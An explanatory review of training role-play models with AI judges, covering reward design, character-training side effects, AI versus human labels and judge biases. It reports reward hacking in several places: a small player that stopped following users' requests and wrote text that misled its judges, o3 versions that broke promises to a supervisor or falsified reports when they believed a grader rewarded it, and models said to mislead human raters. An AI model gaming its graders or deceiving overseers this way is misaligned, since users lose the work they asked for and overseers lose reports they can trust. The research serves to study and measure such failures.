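A judge doesn't need a reference reply. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, had GPT-4o score each reply separately for basic conversation, knowledge of the persona and style. In the usual training method, the player writes several replies to one message, the software adds up each reply's scores, and training makes the replies with above-average totals more probable. The totals hide a problem. Suppose these three replies are all above average:

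| Reply | Conversation | Knowledge | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training reinforces all of these replies equally, so the player doesn't learn which one to copy for better style. Liao and colleagues instead give the most weight to whichever criterion is currently improving fastest compared with its recent trend. If that criterion is style, their method tries to leave out replies such as B, which have a good total but poor style. Their model has 8 billion parameters, but it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude on one role-play test and scored 21% higher than GPT-4o on another.

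They also found that longer replies with more facts could earn higher scores for knowledge even when the extra facts were redundant. This is an example of a player learning to raise its judge's scores without playing the role better, a problem the next section covers. They mixed in replies from a stronger model during training to counter it.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded players for staying consistent over a whole conversation. The players simulate people, such as patients for training AI therapists. Untrained models do this badly. For example, a supposedly depressed patient may become cheerful after a few kind words. A judge, Llama 70B, marked each line as consistent with the role description (1) or not (0), and this mark was the player's reward.

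Training raised consistency over the untrained model by 58.5% for a casual conversation partner, 20.6% for a student and 37.6% for a patient. These must be relative gains, because the casual partner started at about 0.62 on a scale that ends at 1. The main results use the same kind of score that the player learned to maximise, so they show that the training worked as intended but not that the characters became more convincing. People confirmed the improvement, but they checked only ten conversations from the trained models.

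The judge matched human raters fairly well. It agreed with them on whether a line fitted the role description 75% of the time for casual conversation, 90% for students and 88% for patients. People agreed with each other between 71% and 75% of the time. The average agreement rates in the paper's text don't match those in its tables, so some caution is needed.

The researchers point out a deeper problem with the reward. Real people change their minds, and a patient may improve during therapy. A judge that compares every line with the original description may penalise a believable recovery just as it penalises a sudden, implausible one. If the role is supposed to develop, the description has to include that development.

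Reinforcement learning seems to help models play roles in new situations. Li, Lang and colleagues trained models on about 5,000 English conversations and tested them on users from other language backgrounds, fictional characters and longer conversations. Only reinforcement learning consistently improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Training the models to copy a stronger model's written reasoning made them worse. But Liao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 played roles better when a prompt told it to think first. The results may differ because Claude was producing its own reasoning, while the smaller models were imitating another model's.

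Training for other purposes can also affect role-play. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes a way to keep a model's ability to express personas while it learns from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the models' role-play on five aspects, and PerMix-RLVR had the best overall result of the methods compared.

### Side effects on other traits

*Side Effects of Character Training* tests whether training a model to have one trait, such as sarcasm, also changes its other traits. The experiment used EigenBench to score each of the 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B from Open Character Training on all 11 constitutions. The scenarios were moral dilemmas for AI systems, and three larger models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, were added as judges.

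The models gained an average of 156 points over the original Qwen on the constitution each had learned from. The gains ranged from 241 points for sycophancy to 15 for goodness. The goodness gain may have been small because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless. Training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered the goodness score below the original's, even training on the loving constitution, although most people would expect the two traits to go together.

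The most surprising result was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the constitution for misalignment, which rewards hidden malice towards users, while the model trained to be malicious gained only 115.

Some of this may be the judges' mistake. In one dilemma, another AI offers to help a traffic-control system hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model's reply began "Oh yes!" and went on to mock the plan as the work of "an autonomous traffic dictator". A judge that missed the irony would read the reply as agreement.

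In another example, a judge misunderstood its task. A version of Qwen with the malicious constitution in its prompt refused to hide its actions from officials. The judge wrote that this reply fitted the criteria for ethical behaviour well, but its criteria rewarded pleasure in causing harm. EigenBench's weighting is another reason for doubt, because it gives the most malicious models the most influence on this constitution. The researchers suggest weighting all judges equally in such cases.

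They repeated the experiment with the constitutions in the prompt instead of in training. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, apparently because the prompted model's irony was more obvious. But prompting was less dependable than training. The mathematical persona gained 223 points from training and lost 26 from prompting, and the loving persona gained little from a prompt. In the test by Chang and colleagues, however, a prompt made Llama just as loving as training did, so whether a prompt is enough seems to depend on the model or on the questions.

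A prompt can also undo some of the effects of training. The malicious model lost most of its malicious and sarcastic behaviour when it was given the loving constitution as a prompt. The loving model barely changed when it was given the malicious constitution.

Some side effects of training can be measured without a judge. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard multiple-choice tests before and after training and concluded that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced a model's abilities. But their figures also show a drop for Qwen on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Its score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona, and to 47.9% with a persona whose constitution tells it to be honest even when the truth is hard to hear. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed much less, and Gemma's rose slightly.

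## AI labels compared with human labels in training

Anthropic published no comparison of Claude's rankings with human ones in character training, and Open Character Training used no human labels. Testing whether AI labels can replace human ones requires training the same model on each and comparing the results. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 and 2024 for three tasks, none of them role-play.

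### One procedure with two sources of labels

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless replies. The human labels came from preference pairs released by OpenAI and Anthropic. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, judged the same pairs to produce the AI labels. The player was PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model from the same family.

For summaries, the judge first wrote down its thoughts about both candidates. The software added these thoughts to the prompt and read off the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the next token would be "1" or "2". The judge gives some probability to other tokens too, so the software rescaled the two numbers to add up to 1:

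P(first summary is better) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If the judge gives the first summary a probability of 0.60 and the second 0.20, the first summary's score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The judge then sees the same summaries in the opposite order, and the final label averages the scores from both orders. With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with people on 78% of comparisons between summaries, 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

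Human raters then compared the trained players with each other and with the starting model, which had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The table shows how often they preferred the player named first.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

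For the third task, the raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They marked 64% of the starting model's replies as harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

Lee and colleagues call training with AI labels comparable to training with human labels. For summaries and helpful replies, this means that raters liked the results about equally often, with no statistically significant difference. A small difference could still exist, since the raters saw only about 2,000 prompts across all three tasks. Both kinds of training also made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to more than 160, and length can influence raters. After an adjustment for length, the win rates over the starting model fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, which left the two about equal but removed more than half of the apparent improvement.

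The result for harmlessness is harder to interpret because the raters didn't judge whether a harmless reply was also useful. A player that refused every request would have scored 100%.

The players can also differ in ways that an overall preference doesn't show. In reading the summaries, the researchers noticed that the player trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But human raters checked 70 examples and found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

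### Smaller judges and direct scores

The large judge was more capable than the model being trained, so Lee and colleagues also tried a judge of the same size as that model. The smaller judge, PaLM 2 XS, agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet raters preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. With the large judge's labels, the figure was 71%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A likely reason is that random mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model learns from tens of thousands of pairs.

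The small judge worked even better when the researchers trained the player directly on the judge's scores from 1 to 10, without a reward model. Raters then preferred the trained player to the starting model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful replies. They also preferred its summaries to those of the player trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Direct scores avoid a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as the player's answers change. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting player were the same model with the same parameters, so the player improved by learning from its own scores.

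These results give some hope that AI labels can work for role-play, where judges are less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy of 67.6% on RoleRMBench is closer to the small judge's than to the large one's. Its labels could still train a better player if its mistakes were random. But if GPT-5 consistently overlooked anachronisms in well-written replies, the player would learn to write well and ignore the date of the setting, and more labels from GPT-5 wouldn't correct this.

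### When copying works as well as feedback

In 2023, many open models learned from two stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the better GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether the judging was responsible for the improvement, or whether the players had simply gained access to a better model. They trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways:

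- copying GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- copying GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's choices between answers to the other 90%
- copying GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

Adding GPT-4's feedback to training on GPT-3.5's answers raised most models' win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked at least as well for every model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the pairs of answers, its feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

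Their explanation is that feedback can only choose among the answers it sees. Under the usual training objective, the best possible player has these probabilities:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and an excellent answer earns 1 point more than all the others. Training makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. If the starting model writes it once in a million attempts, the trained model writes it only about 2% of the time. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because an answer this rare is unlikely to appear in any preference pair, and the reward model may score it too low. By contrast, a player that copies a stronger model trains on excellent answers from the beginning.

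Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Labels on pairs of the student's answers were always correct, but a student trained on those labels still did worse than one trained to copy the teacher's answers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because how much a player learns from feedback also depends heavily on the player itself. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the preference pairs of two players. Mistral 7B's win rate was 71.1% with pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% with pairs built from those of the much weaker Llama 7B. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% with Mistral's pairs.

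The evaluation also has a weakness, because GPT-4 was the only judge of the players that had learned from it, and no human raters checked the result. This should have favoured the players trained on GPT-4's choices, which makes the success of those that copied its answers more impressive. But GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favour the copies.

Sharma and colleagues' work is consistent with the finding that AI labels can match human ones, since both kinds of labels in that comparison trained the same player on the same pairs. Their work raises the question of whether a developer who has a strong model should use it to label answers when it could write them instead. Writing may even take less compute, since a judge has to read two answers before it chooses one. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether PaLM 2 XS would have done just as well by copying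 summaries from PaLM 2 L. Their player that improved by training on its own scores is better evidence for feedback, because it had no stronger model to learn from.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people may prefer detailed answers that they wouldn't bother to write. Models may likewise recognise good role-play that they can't produce. If a strong model can play Thomas Pender, the lighthouse keeper of 1890, convincingly, a smaller model can copy its replies. If the strong model's replies are too polite for Pender but it can recognise gruffness, its labels can teach the smaller model the gruffness that those replies lack.

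### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Lee and colleagues found that how often a reward model agreed with people was a poor guide to how well the model trained with it would perform. One reward model for summaries predicted human choices 77.9% of the time and another 74.2%, but the model trained with the less accurate one performed better.

A judge's accuracy can mislead because researchers measure it on ordinary answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose a judge scores Pender's replies perfectly except that it gives an extra point to any reply in which he sings a sea shanty. Before training, he sings in one reply out of 1,000, so a shanty appears in only about one test pair in 500, and the judge looks almost flawless. If all the other replies score the same and β is 0.1, the formula above makes shanties 22,000 times more likely relative to other replies, and Pender sings in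 96% of his replies after training.

This is called over-optimisation, and it's a common cause of reward hacking. It can happen without the player having any information about the judge, because training reinforces an answer that the judge overrates just as it reinforces a good one. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the process. With β at 0.2, Pender would sing in only 13% of replies. But the same penalty also slows real improvement.

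Developers can stop training before the damage becomes serious if they have another way to notice it. Lee and colleagues picked four high-reward saved versions of each player, had a separate model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read roughly a dozen answers themselves. But a player that has learned to get high scores from one judge may also get them from another, as a larger experiment showed in March 2026.

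### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason in writing are harder to exploit. To compare the judges under controlled conditions, they treated the scores of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these scores, given on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, mostly by copying gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

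Each judge then trained players with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the players' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before the players' training, on a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the final players |
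|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The judges' rates of agreement with gpt-oss-120b were close together and didn't predict the training results. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed slightly more often than the 4B judge with reasoning, but models trained by the 14B judge ended up with nearly perfect scores from it and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this outcome but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

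The players trained by the judges with copied reasoning got scores from gpt-oss-120b that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from one of these players, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped following users' requests. In all 100, it wrote text that misled the judge into giving it a high score. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

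The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a popular test of language models, GPT-4.1 rated this player's answers above those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This ranked the player, a small model that ignored its instructions, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The other players didn't do as well on these prompts, so the result may depend on the player. Some judges are even easier to mislead and give high scores to very short inputs that contain no real answer.

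The experiment therefore supports reasoning judges less than the table suggests. Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made the small judges better substitutes for it, but they also copied its weaknesses, so a player that learned to exploit them could also exploit the original. Newer judges may be harder to mislead than these two from 2025. Still, a developer who relied on a second model to check the players would have chosen the worst one, though anyone who read a few answers would have noticed the problem.

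### Players that aim at the grader

A player can exploit its judge without knowing that a judge exists, as Pender does with his shanties. Some models reason about how their work will be scored. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tested whether this reasoning changes what the models do. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's output, including a judge.

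In an example they selected, a user asked for a random odd number, but some stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Such prompts don't give a reliable measurement, because a model may suspect that it is being tested and behave accordingly. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed through training:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite.
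2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their style.

Suppose the first copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, while the second copy learns the reverse. If the first uses double marks in 70% of its programs and the second uses them in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points. A model that followed only users' preferences would show a gap in the other direction.

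The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

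Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
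| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and very dishonest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), lists several limits. All the evidence about change over time comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The versions of o3 tested weren't the ones OpenAI released. No one has run this test on role-play.

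If a role-playing model learned the same habit, it might stay in character only when it expected a judge to reward it. High scores in tests with a judge would then not show how it behaves when nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about tests of honesty and safety.

### Whether people can be exploited too

People rarely score a player directly during reinforcement learning, because the training requires too many scores. Each player that Liu and colleagues trained for the full 1,200 steps received more than a million scores. In RLHF, the player learns instead from a reward model trained on human labels, and it can exploit that model's mistakes just as it can exploit a judge's. The stray full stops that Lee and colleagues removed from summaries appeared after training on either human or AI labels.

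More worryingly, the player may learn to exploit people themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes for each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On one version of the question task, people accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 41% before training.

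These figures are no longer good evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. This leaves little reliable evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive the people who rate them, although they repeated only part of the work and didn't show that people can't be misled.

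Two papers also qualify the common view that human raters teach models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices and found no general preference for answers that agree with the user. The preference appeared only for certain claims, users and instructions to the raters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures flattery at several stages of training, also argues against blaming preference data.

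People and reward models share some weaknesses. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, cites evidence that both favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. A player can learn to use these from either kind of label. The strategy that Liu and colleagues discovered depended instead on a judge mistaking text in the answer for information about the task. A person who asked for a story and didn't get one would be much harder to fool this way.

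## Biases in model judges and how they are measured

A judge is biased if something that should make no difference, such as the order of two answers, pushes its verdicts in a consistent direction. Researchers usually test for a bias by changing that one thing and counting how many verdicts change. Deciding what should make no difference is harder, because a long answer may be padded or thorough, and a rude answer may be what the role requires.

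### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers measure it with the swap test that Lee and colleagues used, and count a position flip whenever swapping the answers changes the winner.

Some flips happen by chance, because a judge may change its verdict even when it gets the same prompt again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. If the swap changes 14% of verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the order accounts for 5 percentage points.

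Newer judges did much better on this measure. The order changed 37% and 21% of verdicts, beyond chance, for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the newest judges.

Two other tests from 2026 found more of this bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang audited four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four versions of MiniMax's M2 as judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) reported results for four judges that had to choose a winner, with no ties allowed.

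| Task | Judges | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (chance flips subtracted) | Two from 2024 | 21% and 37% |
| General questions (chance flips subtracted) | Five from 2026 | At most 6% |
| Pairs designed to mislead a judge | Qwen3 1.7B | 32% |
| Pairs designed to mislead a judge | Four versions of MiniMax M2 | 12% to 15% |
| Summaries, no ties allowed | GPT-OSS-120B (lowest of four) | 24% |
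| Summaries, no ties allowed | DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest of four) | 53% |

The last four rows include chance flips, and the judges in them are mostly smaller or older. The closeness of the answers probably matters too, since *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are nearly equal. Role-play comparisons are often close, so a developer shouldn't assume that the 6% applies to them.

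A judge can also score low on position bias when many of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small Qwen3 8B. But a judge that picks the first answer both times in 10 of 100 pairs, and the second both times in another 10, would score zero on this measure, although a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order.

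The direction of position bias differs between judges. In tests on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second summary. One proposed cause, that models attend more to the beginning of a long text, would explain a preference for the first answer but not Haiku's preference for the second.

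Telling the judge to ignore the order doesn't reliably prevent flips. Lukassen and colleagues put that instruction in every prompt, and the older judges still flipped. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, or to count a flip as a tie, as EigenBench does. This doubles the number of judgments and still can't produce a verdict when the judge has no consistent preference. If a judge flips on 53% of pairs, counting flips as ties leaves more than half of the pairs tied. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores a way to find these pairs with less computation, by predicting flips from the judge's internal activity during the first comparison. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't offer for most commercial judges.

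### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers when the extra words add nothing. Some judges instead penalise length. *Reliability without Validity* uses a simple measure, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. But longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation alone doesn't show bias. A stricter test is to pad one answer and check whether the verdict changes.

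The July audit measured verbosity bias by adding the same generic, harmless text to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding still swayed the stronger judges, but less than it swayed the weaker ones.

Lukassen and colleagues found that model judges' bias on padding has reversed. They used pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer, and tested a padded version of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. All five judges from 2026 penalized them, often enough to favor the less clear answer when the clearer one was padded. The benchmark they adapted had padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would make no mistakes on it and its bias would look like good judgment.

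The causes are uncertain because companies don't publish their training data. People who label preference pairs often favour longer answers, and the older judges may have learned this preference from them. Developers may since have trained newer models to be concise.

The change in the direction of length bias also affects how to correct it. Gusev's PingPong lowers the scores of players whose replies are longer than the median, which made sense with judges that rewarded length. If a judge already scores padded replies lower, a wordy player would lose points twice. A developer should therefore test the current judge with padded and shortened versions of the same replies before correcting for length.

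### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), tested whether models could recognise their own summaries and how highly they scored them. GPT-4 recognised its own work much better than two weaker models did. If GPT-4 scores its own summary higher than another model's, that alone doesn't show self-preference, because its summary may be better.

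Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models as the standard. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for answers of equal quality instead:

1. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer on five criteria from 0 to 10. If the average scores of two answers to a question were within 0.25 points, the researchers treated the answers as equally good.
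3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
4. The same model compared equally good answers that other models had written. The researchers picked one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

Self-preference is the rate in the third step minus the rate in the fourth. These are six of the results:

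| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A developer who uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rank a group of models that includes it may therefore place it too low.

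The study's data show no clear link between a judge's ability and its bias toward itself, although the study is often cited as evidence that smarter models are more biased. The researchers also tested how often each judge picked the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Across the twenty models, this ability correlated with self-preference at only about 0.17, which could easily be chance. Still, choosing a more capable judge is no protection against the bias, since LongCat was the best of the twenty at this test and also the most biased toward itself.

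One weakness of the method is that subtracting the fourth step can't fully remove general preferences for a style, although the researchers say it removes them. A judge that likes bullet points, and uses them more than other models do, will often choose its own answers. In the fourth step, the answer with bullet points is the target about half the time, so the preference cancels out of the baseline and remains in the result. The score therefore shows that a judge favours answers like its own, whether or not it recognises them as its own.

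The other weakness is the measure of equal quality, which probably counted some unequal answers as equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the margin that defined a tie. Three experts also sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to include many close cases, into groups of equal quality, and their grouping matched the models' for 79.8% of pairs.

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. The news site Tech Times explains in *When AI Grades AI* (2026) that a model gives high probability to text like its own, and a judge may score probable text higher. Familiarity can't be the only factor, since nine of the twenty models marked their own answers down. *Beyond the Surface* found that a judge's response style and later training data also influence the bias.

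The simplest remedy for self-preference is never to let a model judge its own answers. If that isn't possible, the developer can disguise who wrote them. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that small changes to the text made judges more accurate, although some kinds didn't help. Disguising an answer is riskier in role-play, because rewording a character's line may also remove the voice that the judge is supposed to assess.

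Jinming Yang and colleagues tried another remedy, in which the judge picks a winner on each of five criteria and whichever wins the majority of them wins overall. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested. Most of this came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

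### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour players trained on its output or related to it, so using a different model as the judge doesn't help if the player learned from that judge. Tech Times lists three possible relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

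To isolate leakage, a researcher can train two copies of a small model, one on answers written by model G and the other on answers written by model H. G and H then each compare the two copies' answers to the same prompts. Suppose the copy trained on G's answers wins 60% of comparisons when G judges and 45% when H judges. A real difference in quality should affect both judges' verdicts, so the 15-point gap suggests leakage. To find out whether G, H or both are biased, the researcher needs human raters or a third judge with no link to either copy.

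Open Character Training and the experiments by Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out leakage, because the same model taught and judged the players. The study of twenty models also leaves this open, because it couldn't fully separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of related models.

The remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to the player's teachers, but this is difficult because companies rarely disclose what they train on, and much of the text on the internet now comes from models. A leaderboard can therefore favour one family of models without anyone intending it or being able to detect it. Developers who trained the player themselves at least know which model taught it, so they can choose a judge from another family.

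### Repeated votes and unreadable verdicts

Some developers ask the same judge several times and take the majority vote. The July audit tested this and found that repeated votes share most of their mistakes. On pairs designed to mislead a judge, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, five votes from a Qwen3 judge count as barely more than one, and five from a MiniMax judge as about 1.3 or 1.4. Qwen3 1.7B was 46.3% accurate with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

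The audit also found a source of error in the program that extracts the verdict from a judge's text. In one of the audit's experiments, two judges debated for up to three rounds. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the judge's previous vote. The researchers hadn't saved the judges' text, so nobody can tell how often this happened. When they paired Qwen3 1.7B with a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the last, but some of that rise may have come from unreadable first verdicts being recorded as votes for A.

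If a program counts verdicts it can't read as votes for answer A, the result can look like position bias. Suppose a judge has no bias but the program can't read 10% of its verdicts. If A and B each win half of the readable ones, A ends up with 55% of the votes.

A similar fault may explain an odd result in the study of twenty models. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM 4.5 Air are capable models, but they picked the clearly better of two answers only 51% to 55% of the time. The prompt required a one-letter reply, and two of the three normally reason at length before answering. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by saving every reply and reporting unreadable verdicts separately.

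### When the judge has a role

A developer can give the judge a role too, usually that of a strict examiner. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this because his judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave nearly everything high marks. It was scoring four models' explanations of whether a text was positive, neutral or negative, with 400 texts and nine criteria. Overton added three lines to the prompt, the first of which was "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." These are the average scores for coherence, out of 5:

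| Model judged | Ordinary prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| Phi 4 | 4.87 | 4.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.86 | 3.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.84 | 4.31 |

The harsh prompt lowered GPT-OSS's own score much more than the others, which moved it from third place to last. It did not help separate the models on relevance, where nearly every answer still got a 5.

Overton had no human scores for comparison, so the experiment shows that the role changed the verdicts, but not whether it improved them. The harsh judge may have correctly penalized real gaps in GPT-OSS's explanations, or it may have penalized them too heavily. A wider spread of scores is useful only if it reflects real differences.

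Other roles can change what the judge values as well as how strict it is. In EigenBench, personas based on historical figures interpreted the same constitution for kindness differently. In role-play, a judge told to act as a fan of the book might forgive an anachronism in a lively scene, while one told to act as a historian would not. Neither is necessarily wrong, so the developer should choose the judge's role according to whose opinion matters.

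### Errors and differences in standards

Two judges can disagree because one misreads the answers or because they give weight to different qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 judges choose the better answer from each pair. The judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, one attribute at a time and with the answers shown in both orders. These comparisons took about 183 million model calls.

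The judges mostly agreed on the answers' attributes. Even two judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of them. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. But all 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful.

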